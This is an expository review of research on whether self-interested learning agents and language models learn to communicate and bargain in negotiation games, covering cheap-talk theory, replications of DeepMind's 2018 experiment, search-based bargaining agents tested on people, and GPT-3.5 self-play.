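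Language models already share a language when they start to negotiate, so they only have to work out whether to trust each other. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models with conflicting private projects draw on a common stock of resources. Free talk raised the pairs' joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. Talk was especially valuable in that game because both models got nothing if they asked for more than the stock held. Still, the result shows that agents with conflicting interests can benefit from cheap talk, provided they don't have to invent the words.

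Cao and colleagues suggest that self-interested agents ignored the talk partly because of the single-game format. Suppose B's symbols come to mean that it will take only the peppers, but its hidden proposal claims the whole pool. A finds out only after accepting, when the game is over. The two agents meet again millions of times in training, but neither remembers earlier games, so A can't punish B by refusing its next proposal. If they played repeatedly and remembered what had happened, B would have something to lose by misleading A, and A would have more reason to believe it.

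Cao and colleagues found some encouragement in *Cooperating with machines*, where players of repeated games could send each other messages from a fixed list before each round. Those messages had helped agents cooperate, but people had written them and programmed how they related to the agents' behaviour. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could learn to do something similar for themselves. Researchers have since studied this question with language models.

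## Why the talk channel went unused: the 2021 replication

Noukhovitch and colleagues showed in 2021 that self-interested agents can learn to use a talk channel in this game, even in single negotiations with no memory of earlier ones. To get this result, they changed the rule for ending a negotiation. They also suggest why DeepMind's 2018 agents ignored talk. Under the original rule, one agent took almost everything when neither could see the other's proposals, so that agent had nothing to gain by informing its partner. Angeliki Lazaridou of DeepMind co-wrote both the 2018 and 2021 papers.

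### How much cheap talk can convey

The theory comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

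Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, works through a simple version. The sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses a number a. Their payoffs are

receiver: −(θ − a)²

sender: −(θ + b − a)²

The receiver does best with a = θ and the sender with a = θ + b, so b measures how far their interests diverge.

If b is 0.1 and the receiver believes exact reports, the sender will add 0.1 to each one, and the receiver will learn to subtract it. A vaguer message can be credible, though. Suppose the sender says "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The receiver then chooses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender with θ = 0.3 would like the receiver to choose 0.4, which is halfway between the two. Senders on either side of 0.3 therefore do best by truthfully saying "low" if they are below it and "high" if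 they are above it.

Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium in their model has this form, with the sender in effect revealing only which range contains its number. In Wolitzky's version, the boundaries between ranges obey

θ_(n+1) = 2θ_n − θ_(n−1) + 4b

so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. When b is 0.01, up to seven ranges fit between 0 and 1. When b is 0.1, only two fit, and from 0.25 upwards there is room for only one, so the message conveys nothing. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and corrected them, but the theorem itself was right.)

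Players whose interests partly conflict can therefore still talk usefully if the conflict is small enough. Cao and colleagues saw their result as agreeing with the theory, and so did the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. But the theory explains the result only if the players' interests in the item game conflict too much for talk to be useful. The agents' failure to use the channel doesn't show that they do, because an equilibrium with meaningless messages always exists, however close the players' interests are.

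Talk also seems likely to be more useful in the item game than in a game about one number. *Credible Comparisons in Multi-Issue Bargaining* finds that when players bargain over several issues as a bundle, they can credibly say which issue matters more to them, even if their interests are directly opposed on every issue. If B says it cares more about peppers than cherries, A can concede peppers to improve the chance of a deal. When the players settle each issue separately, the player receiving the offers lies about which matters more.

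Wolitzky gives a related example with a seller who has two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better. This communication raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Learning to talk on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues first tested learning agents in a simpler game than negotiation, where they could set the degree of conflict exactly. The sender has a target somewhere on a circle, and the receiver's target lies b degrees further round:

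T_R = (T_S + b) mod 360

The sender sees its own target, a point on a circle, and sends one symbol with no preset meaning. The receiver sees only the symbol and chooses a point on the circle. Each agent learns only to reduce its own error, which is the angle between the chosen point and its own target.

Suppose b is 60° and the sender's target is at 40°, which puts the receiver's at 100°. If the receiver chooses 70°, both agents have an error of 30°. If it chooses 100°, its own error is zero and the sender's is 60°. The two errors add up to 60° for any choice between the targets. If the symbols mean nothing, the receiver can only guess, and each agent's error averages 90°, for an average total of 180°. When b is 180°, the total is 180° whatever the receiver chooses, so any gain for one agent is a loss for the other.

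The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks at seven values of b, from 0° to 180°, and tried 100 combinations of training settings for each value. Each run lasted 480,000 games. At moderate values of b, the agents did better than guessing without any extra reward for talking. The lowest total error rose in proportion to b, and at 120° the transfer of information became "chaotic and negligible".

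Some of that rise comes from the game itself, because even perfect play leaves a total error of b. The result at b = 120° is stronger evidence that conflict makes talk harder to learn, because the agents could have reduced their total error from 180° to 120° but achieved almost none of that reduction.

The agents usually didn't settle on a fixed code. If a sender learns that the receiver adds 60° to each message, it can gain by naming a point 60° further back. The receiver can then gain by adding 120°. In Wolitzky's example, ranges of increasing length stop this. On a circle, the ranges can't keep growing because the last one borders the first.

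Noukhovitch and colleagues chose to study agents that were still adjusting to each other, because equilibrium analysis shows which codes are possible but not which ones agents will learn. Their results support the general idea that talk conveys less as conflict grows, but they don't directly test Crawford and Sobel's theorem.

### When a message helps only one side

Total error can be low even when one agent does badly. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment with senders that sent numbers instead of symbols. The sender drew each number from a bell curve whose centre and width it learned. Total errors were lower than with symbols, which would usually count as better communication. But in the best runs at 120° and 150°, the receiver hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender's error was usually close to b, which is higher than it would have been if the messages had meant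 nothing.

The table shows why the total is misleading, using b = 120°.

| What the receiver does | Sender's error | Receiver's error | Total | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses (average errors) | 90° | 90° | 180° | 16,200 |
| Hits its own target | 120° | 0° | 120° | 14,400 |
| Stops halfway between the targets | 60° | 60° | 120° | 7,200 |

The total is 120° whether the receiver takes the whole benefit or shares it equally.

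Following research on animal signals, Noukhovitch and colleagues count an exchange as communication only if both sides benefit. If one side gains at the other's expense, they call it manipulation. A receiver can manipulate a sender by reading information the sender would do better to hide, as happened here. A sender can also steer a receiver into a poor choice, as when a negotiator successfully fakes interest in an item it doesn't value. In the circle game, being read harms the sender only when b is above 90°. When b is 30°, a sender whose partner reads it perfectly has an error of 30°, compared with the 90° it would average without communication.

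Measures of influence don't distinguish communication from manipulation. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* proposed checking how much a message changes the receiver's action, which works when agents share a goal. But in a competitive game, a receiver that exploits the sender also responds strongly to its messages, so it scores high too. Other researchers had used a similar measure as an extra reward, which could encourage manipulation as well as communication.

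Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest choosing training settings by the sum of squared errors, which favours splitting the error equally. They call this a heuristic, and it can favour an outcome that harms one agent. In the table, complete exploitation at 120° scores better than guessing (14,400 against 16,200, where lower is better), although the sender is worse off. A more reliable check is to compare each agent's error with its error without communication.

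The exploitation depended on how the sender learned the curve's spread. When it learned the logarithm of the spread instead of the spread itself, the two agents' errors were much more equal, even at 120°, and total errors at 120° and 150° fell. The breakdown at 120° in the first experiment therefore depends on the kind of message and how the agents learn to produce it, and isn't a fixed limit for self-interested agents.

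### Repeating the 2018 experiment

DeepMind's code wasn't public, so Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the negotiation game with help from the original authors and used the same training settings. They trained only self-interested pairs. Their results with visible proposals largely matched the 2018 results, but they couldn't reproduce the result for talk alone, even after several weeks of investigation.

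| Channel | 2018 experiment | 2021 replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | B takes nearly everything | A takes nearly everything |
| Talk only | One agent takes everything, but the winner keeps changing | A takes nearly everything |
| Proposals only | About equal | About equal, A slightly ahead |
| Both | About equal | About equal, A slightly ahead |

In the replication, adding talk to a silent game changed almost nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe Cao and colleagues' original talk-only result as a fairly equal split. They consider their own result more plausible because it would be odd for cheap talk to turn complete domination by one agent into a fair division. But Cao and colleagues had written that the agents alternated in taking everything, which looks like an equal split only when averaged. On this reading, both experiments found that talk produced no compromise, though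 they differ on which agent won and how consistently.

Silent agents accept proposals without seeing them, so either agent can win. If B habitually accepts A's first proposal, A learns to claim the whole pool, and B can't gain by refusing as long as A would reject any counterproposal. B can win if it refuses on turn 2 and claims the pool itself, and A has learned to accept on turn 3. DeepMind's silent self-interested pairs took 3.00 turns on average, which fits this second pattern and B's dominance in that experiment.

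Noukhovitch and colleagues think A's victory makes sense because, in the ultimatum game, the player who makes the offer has the advantage. The comparison is loose, because the responder in that game can't make a counter-offer, while B always has time for at least one. They found that randomizing the turn limit, DeepMind's remedy for one-sided games, didn't remove A's advantage. Small differences in training may decide which agent learns to give in first.

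### Agents that could show or hide their numbers

To test whether inventing a code was simply too hard for the agents, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave them messages that didn't need one. For each of the three item types, an agent chose whether to show a number or replace it with zero:

message = m · u

Here m is a list of three choices, each 1 for "show" or 0 for "hide", and is multiplied entry by entry with u, a list of three numbers. It is unclear whether u holds the agent's proposal or its private values, because Noukhovitch and colleagues write that the agents masked their proposals but use u for private values elsewhere in the paper. Either way, an agent could reveal all three numbers by choosing "show" three times.

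The scores were the same as with ordinary talk. B tended to show its numbers, while A hid all of its own.

A benefits from hiding because it gets far more than B in silence. When B can see proposals, it can refuse a greedy one, and the two agents end up with roughly equal shares. A would therefore lose about half of what it gets in silence by revealing its proposals. B gets almost nothing in silence, so it has little to lose by being open. This argument is most convincing if the masks covered proposals. If they covered private values instead, A might still benefit from hiding them, but the scores with visible proposals wouldn't measure how much A would lose by revealing its values.

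A's behaviour is also better evidence than B's. A sends its first message before B decides whether to accept, so what A reveals can affect the result. If B accepts on turn 2, the game ends before A can respond to anything B reveals, so training puts little pressure on B to reveal or hide its numbers.

The experiment suggests that the difficulty of inventing a code wasn't the main obstacle to using the talk channel. The agents could hide numbers but couldn't lie about them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would believe messages that might be false. Wolitzky makes the same distinction in economic theory between models of verifiable information and models of cheap talk.

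### An ending rule that makes silence costly

Noukhovitch and colleagues thought that B learned too easily to accept whatever A proposed, so they made the game ignore the agents' signals of acceptance. A negotiation then ended only when an agent repeated the proposal its partner had just made.

A deal is hard to reach without talking because each agent has to exactly match a proposal it can't see. A pool of five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, for example, can be split in 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 ways. B can no longer give A the whole pool by accepting blindly.

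With visible proposals, the agents' rewards followed much the same pattern as before, except that B was slightly ahead. In silence, both agents did equally badly. With talk alone, both scored clearly higher than in silence, so the talk counts as communication rather than manipulation. Their scores still fluctuated during training, and their total reward was low.

Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the low total to conflict between the agents. If both value every item equally, for instance, one can gain only what the other loses. But conflict can't be the whole explanation, because agents whose proposals were visible did better with the same kinds of pools under the same rule. The agents that could only talk also had to give their symbols a meaning, which is probably part of the difficulty.

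The low total also means that talking pairs under the new rule may have had lower joint scores than silent pairs under the original rule. Under the original rule, one agent in a silent pair took nearly everything, which is very unequal but still yields roughly 73% of the highest joint score. Silent pairs did much worse under the new rule, so talk had more room to help.

It is also unclear whether the agents described their private values or named a split for the partner to copy. Naming a split would be enough to raise both scores, even if neither agent learned anything about what the other wanted. Both agents can see the pool, so a silent pair could have settled on a fixed rule, such as always giving A the cherries, but the trained pairs evidently didn't find a good one. Cao and colleagues' method of predicting the agents' values from their messages could help distinguish these possibilities.

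### A shared interest in being understood

Self-interested agents learned to communicate in both the circle game and the modified negotiation game, using standard training methods. This refutes the claim that language can emerge only between cooperative agents. The agents learned to communicate in single games, so repeated play isn't necessary, although it might still help.

The replication is consistent with a weaker version of Cao and colleagues' hypothesis, in which each agent needs something to gain from being understood. The new ending rule gave the agents that incentive, because both scored zero if they couldn't match proposals. The replication also strengthens the finding that self-interested pairs make no good use of talk under the original rule. Noukhovitch and colleagues didn't retrain the prosocial pairs, so their work gives no reason to doubt that those pairs benefited from talk.

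Later work supports comparing scores with a silent version of the same game. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) describes a version of the game in which agents ask for fractions of each drink, such as 90% of the soda and 30% of the water. Agents in this game can do significantly better than random play even without a communication channel, so a good score doesn't show that they are talking.

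The 2026 experiment with language models by Yao and colleagues includes a silent comparison at three levels of conflict.

| Compatibility of the two models' goals | Joint efficiency without talk | Joint efficiency with talk | Share of the gap to 100% that talk closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive | 18.0% | 63.2% | 55% |
| Mixed | 29.0% | 75.3% | 65% |
| Fully compatible | 56.8% | 87.2% | 70% |

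Talk added more percentage points when the models competed than when their goals were fully compatible, because competing pairs did so badly in silence. But it closed a larger share of the gap as the models' goals became more compatible, which fits the pattern in the circle game. Even with talk, competing models reached the highest possible joint result in only 33.0% of rounds, compared with 70.2% for models with fully compatible goals.

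## Agents that infer the partner's values by search, tested on people

Offers can reveal what a player wants even when nobody talks. If B keeps asking for balls, A can guess that B values them. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, built agents at Google DeepMind that make such guesses and use them to plan. The agents can exchange proposals but not messages, and they learned without any human data. When people played them for money, the partners of the agent selected for fairness averaged 7.39 points, more than the 6.93 that people averaged when playing each other. Two agents selected for competitiveness earned fewer points for themselves than the fair one.

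### A huge game with a small secret

Each player has up to five moves. An information state is everything a player knows when it has to move: the pool, its own values and the offers so far. Li and colleagues counted 142 different sets of values a player can have, and an average of 23.5 legal moves per turn in random play. The first player makes its fifth decision after eight moves, so it has about

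142 × 23.5⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³

information states. The second player has about 5.7 × 10¹¹. No program can learn a separate answer for each of these, so the agents use neural networks that generalise from the states they have met.

Exact inference means listing every hidden possibility that fits what the agent has seen and calculating how likely the partner's moves would be under each. Li and colleagues consider this impractical in large games, and learned guesses matter more when there are more possibilities to list. But in this game only the partner's values are hidden, and each pool of items allows few candidates. Li and Wellman calculated the probabilities exactly in the same game in 2024, and Li and colleagues used an exact version as a benchmark for their own method.

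### What one offer reveals

For the pool of one book, two hats and three balls, suppose A starts by treating all fourteen possible sets of B's values as equally likely. B asks for the book and the three balls, leaving A both hats. The whole pool is worth 10 points to B, so this offer is worth 10 minus twice B's value for a hat. That is at least 8 points in the seven sets where B values a hat at 0 or 1, and less in the other seven.

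Now suppose A expects partners to make this offer 30% of the time when it is worth at least 8 points to them, and 5% of the time otherwise. (These two figures are invented for the example.) Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

P(values | offer) = P(offer | values) · P(values) / P(offer)

Here P(offer) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. The probability of each of the first seven sets rises from 7.1% to 12.2%, and that of each other set falls to 2.0%. The probability that hats are worthless to B rises from 29% to 49%, and A's average estimate of a hat's value to B falls from 1.7 points to 0.8. A can now expect to get the hats while giving up little in return, and can insist on some balls as well.

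A's conclusion depends on how it expects partners to behave. If B had feigned interest in the hats, the same assumptions would have led A to misjudge B's values. An agent trained with many partners who ask for items worthless to them would learn to infer less from such demands. Li and colleagues don't report how often their agents made these demands.

### Guesses, search and a growing set of partners

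The agent guesses the partner's values using a network that takes the information state and, for each type of item, gives a probability to each value from 0 to 10. The training program has the partner's real values, so it can correct the network after each simulated game. The agent draws the three values separately, so the whole pool may not be worth 10. When it isn't, the program substitutes the nearest set of values that makes it worth 10. In the example pool, a draw of 4, 3 and 2 would make the pool worth 16, so the program would substitute 3, 2 and 1.

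Before each move, the agent runs 300 simulations. For each one it draws a set of values for the partner and also a strategy, favouring strategies that fit the partner's moves so far. It then plays the negotiation forward. At its own turns in the simulation, it picks the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

where Q(a) is the average result of a in earlier simulations, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that point. A second network supplies p(a), a first impression of how good the move is, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards promising moves that it has neglected. When a simulation reaches a new information state, another network estimates the final result. After the last simulation, the agent makes the move it has tried most often.

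Facebook's 2017 agent also simulated the rest of the conversation, but always with the same agreeable partner. Li and colleagues get a wider range of partners from a procedure called Policy-Space Response Oracles. It starts with one simple strategy per player, such as moving at random. The program plays the strategies against each other, records their average scores in a table and uses it to choose a mixture of strategies. A new agent trains for 10,000 games against fixed partners drawn from that mixture and is then added to the strategies, and the cycle repeats. Later agents therefore train with partners that have already learned to exploit weak play.

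To test whether the guesses helped, the researchers ran the search with several ways of guessing the partner's values. The learned guesses worked about as well as random legal ones early in training, and later about as well as the exact probabilities or even the partner's real values. Against the strongest of the three test partners, a standard learner without search still had not matched these results after 20,000 games.

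A full search, at about 1,000 simulations per decision, would have taken too much computing for the tournament of price-haggling agents in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026). The tournament's search agent instead guesses the partner's price limit from a range that starts at the partner's last offer, and compares possible counter-offers against those guesses without looking several moves ahead.

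### The Nash bargaining score as a goal

The Nash bargaining score is the quantity that Nash's 1950 solution maximises, the product of the two sides' gains over no deal:

S = (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

Here u is a player's score and d is what the player gets without a deal, which is zero in this game. Across the five Pareto-optimal splits of the example pool, the joint score falls only from 16 to 10, while the Nash score falls from 60 to 0. An agent that maximises the Nash score therefore has no reason to take everything. Li and colleagues chose this score because it rewards efficient deals and balances the two sides' gains.

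The researchers used Nash's bargaining solution in two ways. First, they used it to choose the mixture of training partners. In Colored Trails, a three-player trading game on a board, rules based on Nash's solution took five of the top six places for getting close to the Pareto-optimal outcomes, but none of the Deal or No Deal agents they tested on people used such a rule. Second, they changed the goal of the search so that each simulation counts the product of both players' points instead of the agent's own points. This makes the agent's guesses about its partner's values more important, because a self-interested agent needs those values only to predict what the partner will do, whereas an agent maximising the product also needs them to judge how good a deal is.

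### Five agents and 129 people

Li and colleagues recruited 346 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants; 217 played each other and 129 played the agents. All had passed a test on the rules, which about 29% of test-takers failed. They earned $2.50 plus $0.10 per point. Each person played five games of at most two minutes, and those in the agent group played each of five agents once.

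The researchers had trained over 100 agents with different goals and mixtures of partners, and chose among them by playing them all against each other. The two competitive agents scored best against a mixture of strong agents. The cooperative agent ranked first by both joint score and Nash score, and the fair agent had the smallest gaps between the two sides' scores. The fifth agent had learned by self-play without search.

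| Agent | Goal | Agent's score | People's score | Nash score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play learner | own points | 6.50 | 5.86 | 38.1 |
| Cooperative | Nash product | 6.17 | 6.71 | 41.4 |
| Fair | Nash product | 5.98 | 7.39 | 44.2 |
| Competitive 1 | own points, with a penalty for inequality | 5.49 | 5.14 | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | own points | 5.54 | 6.00 | 33.1 |

Games between the fair agent and a person averaged 6.69 points per player (95% confidence interval 6.34 to 7.01), nearly as many as games between two people (interval 6.72 to 7.14). The fair agent reached this average by leaving its partners the larger share of the points. The self-play learner earned the most for itself, but its partners scored lower than people did with each other.

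The Nash scores in the table are close to the product of the two average scores, so they are a poor measure of fairness in individual games. If an agent took all 10 points in half its games and its partners took all 10 in the rest, both sides would average 5 and the Nash score would be 25, even though every deal was completely one-sided.

### Why the competitive agents earned less

"Competitive" describes how these agents did against other agents. The first competitive agent scored 7.19 points against the cooperative one, which got only 4.43. Against a copy of itself, it scored 4.97. People seem to have conceded less than the cooperative agent did, which would explain why the competitive agent scored only 5.49 against them. This is an inference from the scores, since Li and colleagues don't describe the individual negotiations.

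Failed negotiations may account for much of the difference. Of the 547 games between people and agents, 21 ended with no deal, but the study doesn't report which agents were involved. If all 21 were with the two competitive agents, those agents averaged about 6.1 points in the deals they closed, almost the same as the cooperative agent's 6.17 over all games. If the failures were spread evenly, the competitive agents must have scored lower in the deals they closed. Chance could also have played a part, because the confidence intervals for the agents' own scores overlap (4.87 to 6.11 for the first competitive agent and 5.66 to 6.64 for the cooperative one). Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between their partners' scores, 5.14 against 6.71.

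A competitive agent can do well with people. The self-play learner ranked near the top against strong agents and earned more from people than any of the others.

The results are weak evidence about the effect of the reward. One of the competitive agents had a goal that penalised inequality, so the labels don't separate selfish goals from generous ones. The agents also chose their moves differently. The competitive ones drew on the strategies in their own final population, while the cooperative and fair ones ran a new search against the final mixture of partners. Li and colleagues suggest that the fair agent adapted well because it had trained with a broad mixture, or because it maximised the product. But the cooperative agent had both advantages too, so neither explains why the fair agent did better, if it really did. DeepMind's 2018 comparison of self-interested and prosocial pairs isolated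 the reward's effect better because it changed only the reward.

### Why nearly every game ended in a deal

People playing each other reached a deal in 482 of 483 games, or 99.8%, and people playing the agents did so in 96.2%. In Facebook's 2017 data, people reached a deal with each other in 80.1% of negotiations. Most of the increase probably comes from how the researchers ran the later study, since better agents can't affect games between people.

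One likely reason is that players exchanged offers instead of free text. Accepting an offer settled the split at once, whereas a misunderstanding in Lewis and colleagues' free-text game could leave both players with zero. Another likely reason is money. A player who refused a 5-point deal in DeepMind's study gave up 50 cents, while workers in Facebook's study could lose at most a five-cent bonus. The test on the rules may also have helped. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

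Li and colleagues excluded games that ran past two minutes, which were 6.3% of games between people and 15.2% of games with agents. The 129 people should have played 645 games with the agents, but 98 of these timed out. Counting the excluded games as no deal would lower the deal rate with agents from 96.2% to 81.6%, and the rate between people to 93–94%. Some of the excluded games were probably ordinary slow ones, because the agents waited about ten seconds before each move to imitate a person. But long haggling also takes time, so the rule may have removed some games in which an agent was stubborn. Facebook's 2017 study, by contrast, counted games as failures when people walked away from its agents.

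### Knowing the partner's values is not enough

An agent that infers its partner's values can make both sides better off and still be open to exploitation. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, gave language models a written procedure for inferring values in Deal or No Deal. The model starts by treating every possible set of partner values as equally likely. It proposes the split best for itself among those that might be envy-free, meaning neither side would prefer the other's share. It then updates the probabilities after each refusal.

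They tried this on 44 hard scenarios in which the two players wanted similar things. With two of the three models, the agents narrowed the partner's values to about three possibilities, and the true values were among them 95% of the time. When both agents followed the procedure, they always reached a deal, with joint scores between 12.1 and 12.3, compared with a best possible average of 12.48. Without the procedure, the same three models had joint scores of 5.7 to 11.1.

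However, when only one agent used the procedure, the other agent scored higher in all six pairings. With GPT-4o, for example, that agent scored 3.66 and its partner 6.18. Hua and colleagues blame the fairness requirement, which leads the agent to make generous offers to a partner that doesn't reciprocate. They also warn that deception could lead to wrong inferences, since the procedure assumes that partners refuse offers for rational reasons.

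They conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents face a prisoner's dilemma when choosing whether to use the procedure, because each side does better without it but both would do better if both used it than if neither did. This conclusion relies on a score of 5.07 for the second player when only it uses the procedure, but their results table gives 5.70, which matches the reported joint score. With 5.70, the second player does slightly better by using the procedure even when the first doesn't, so the choice is not a prisoner's dilemma.

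Language models can also fail to use information they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood it. But when only the seller had the summary, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse, because sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. DeepMind's search avoids this problem because it scores each possible move by its likely result.

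### The training method changes the joint result too

Li and Wellman compared 17 ways of producing an agent for this game, without human players. They ran each method from ten random starting points, because a single lucky run can make a method look good, and then had the resulting agents play each other. The table shows some results for the version with ten turns and no penalty for delay. Regret is how many points an agent loses by not using the best available method when its partner is drawn from a mixture of methods that none of the methods can beat. The Nash score is the agent's score in games with those same partners.

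| Method | Regret | Average score against all methods | Nash score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-NaD with search | 0.00 | 6.16 | 44.0 |
| R-NaD | 0.05 | 5.98 | 42.0 |
| Independent PPO with search | 0.48 | 6.09 | 36.4 |
| Independent PPO | 0.77 | 5.65 | 30.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.12 | 5.80 | 38.7 |
| Always refuse and demand the maximum | 1.80 | 4.02 | 6.6 |
| Always accept | 3.19 | 3.77 | 27.0 |

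PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and R-NaD is a self-play method that had earlier reached human level at the board game Stratego. Both train each player on its own points, yet their Nash scores were 30.2 and 42.0 respectively. If the two sides earn equal points, those scores correspond to about 5.5 and 6.5 points each. Agents can therefore reach much better joint results while each is still trained only on its own points. Adding search during play lowered regret for every method it was tested with, and it raised independent PPO's Nash score by about 6.

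The ranking also depended on the rules of the game. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners of varying skill and tends to produce agents that agree readily. In a second version of the game, each round had a 12.5% chance of ending the talks, and payoffs shrank by 6.5% per round. The Fictitious Co-Play agent's regret fell from 1.12 to 0.36 in this version, and its Nash score rose from 38.7 to 43.3. The agent that always refused did even worse than in the first version, with a Nash score of 2.3.

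In both versions, the methods with the lowest regret also had some of the highest Nash scores. The competitive agents from the 2023 study had Nash scores of only about 25 when they played copies of themselves. Their poor joint results may therefore come more from imperfect training than from any need for strong bargainers to be wasteful. However, Li and Wellman's agents have not yet been tested against people.

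## Language models trained to care more or less about the other side

DeepMind's 2018 agents were trained with rewards that counted their partner's points either fully or not at all. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, added a third reward that falls as the partner's score rises. They used self-play to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal under each of the three rewards. When the reward counted the partner's points fully or not at all, the model's scores rose more than tenfold, mostly because it learned to follow the rules and finish its games.

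GPT-3.5 was superseded long ago. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the version used in the experiment and for fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, after which nobody can rerun the experiment as it was. The experiment's design now matters more than its scores, because it varies the reward while leaving the model and the game almost unchanged.

### One formula for three kinds of player

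Player A's reward in this experiment is

R_A = r_A + λ r_B

where r_A and r_B are the two players' points. With λ = 0 the reward is self-interested, and with λ = 1 it is prosocial. With λ = −1, A is rewarded for its lead over B. The table applies the formula to the Pareto-optimal splits of the pool with one book, two hats and three balls.

| Points (A, B) | A's reward, λ = 1 | A's reward, λ = 0 | A's reward, λ = −1 |
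| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 10 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| 7, 8 | 15 | 7 | −1 |
| 8, 6 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 9, 4 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = −1 the two players' rewards always add up to zero. None of the 24 splits of this pool gives both players the same number of points, so any deal gives one of them a negative reward, which is worse than the zero it would get from no deal. That player can block the deal by entering a split that doesn't match. Two players who knew each other's values would therefore never reach a deal over this pool.

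As in Facebook's version, the players talk first and then enter their splits separately. Players who said nothing would therefore rarely score, much as in the 2021 replication after its ending rule changed.

### Learning from above-average games

Liao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules and its private values in a prompt, with no example dialogues. In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, which produced 1,000 records, one from each player's side. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to imitate the records with above-average rewards. The fine-tuned model played the next round's games, and training continued for up to ten rounds.

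The untrained model reached a deal in 6.8% of its games (about 34 out of 500) and averaged 0.4 points under the self-interested reward, so any player that scored a single point was above average and passed this filter. The first round therefore taught the model to reach a deal, whatever the deal was worth.

The filter's threshold rose with the models' scores, but it was the same for every pool. Some pools allow a joint score of 18 or 19, while others allow only 10 or 11 because the players want the same things. Once prosocial models averaged 12, the filter discarded even the best possible deals in the low-scoring pools and kept deals well below the maximum in the high-scoring ones.

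### Results in self-play and with people

The researchers also tested the models with people from Mechanical Turk, inviting 60 workers and collecting 1,175 games. Workers earned $0.20 for each point they scored in the self-interested game and $0.10 for each point of the joint score in the prosocial one. A worker who refused a five-point deal in the self-interested game lost a dollar, far more than anyone could lose in Facebook's study. The table compares the untrained model with the trained one. The last column is the share of all games, including those without a deal, that ended in a Pareto-optimal split.

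| Reward and partner | Score | Deals | Pareto-optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interested, self-play | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% |
| Self-interested, with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% |
| Prosocial, self-play | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Prosocial, with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

(Prosocial scores are joint scores, so they run about twice as high. The best possible averages in self-play were 7.5 and 15.)

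The untrained model did far better with people under the prosocial reward than under the self-interested one. People who shared its score helped it, for instance by suggesting which items to propose, while people competing with it had less reason to help.

In the prosocial game, 89.6% of self-play games ended in a Pareto-optimal split, compared with 38.0% of games with people. Part of this gap comes from failed games, but the deals made with people were also less often Pareto-optimal (about 59%, compared with about 98% in self-play). Liao and colleagues observed that people sometimes didn't read the model's overly long messages to the end and then entered a split that didn't match. Copies of the model don't have this trouble, so self-play didn't discourage long messages.

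The score of 11.6 with people also overstates how well the final model did. Scores peaked there and fell before the tenth round, while the deal rate of 64.0% comes from after that round. The best possible average is about 15 per deal, so a model that reaches a deal in 64% of its games can average at most about 9.6 per game. The last rounds of self-play seem to have lowered the prosocial model's score with people by at least two points per game, even though it was doing well in games against itself.

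Self-interested models reached Pareto-optimal splits slightly more often with people than with copies of themselves, but their rate with people was only 49.0%, so they still missed many good trades.

### Better rule-following, not better bargaining

Under the self-interested reward, deals were worth roughly 6 points to the model both before and after training, but more games ended in a deal after training. Liao and colleagues checked this by correlating the model's score with the number of training rounds it had completed. With people, the correlation was 0.29 for all games and −0.04 for games that ended in a deal. In self-play, the corresponding correlations were 0.44 and 0.34, so the model got somewhat better deals from its own copy, but this improvement didn't carry over to people.

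The untrained model invented items, forgot its own values and sent messages in the wrong format. The game program returned an error message after each mistake and ended the game after five in a row, which happened in 22% of prosocial games. After training, fewer than 1% of games contained any error.

A further test supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 once on 300 of Facebook's human dialogues in which the players had scored points. It then averaged 5.3 points in self-play and 4.8 with people, almost as many as after ten rounds of self-play from scratch. Two rounds of self-play after the fine-tuning raised the scores to 6.2 and 5.7. Gains this small are hard to trust, because a model that started from dialogues written by GPT-4 scored 5.8 with people after its second round of self-play and 3.6 after its third.

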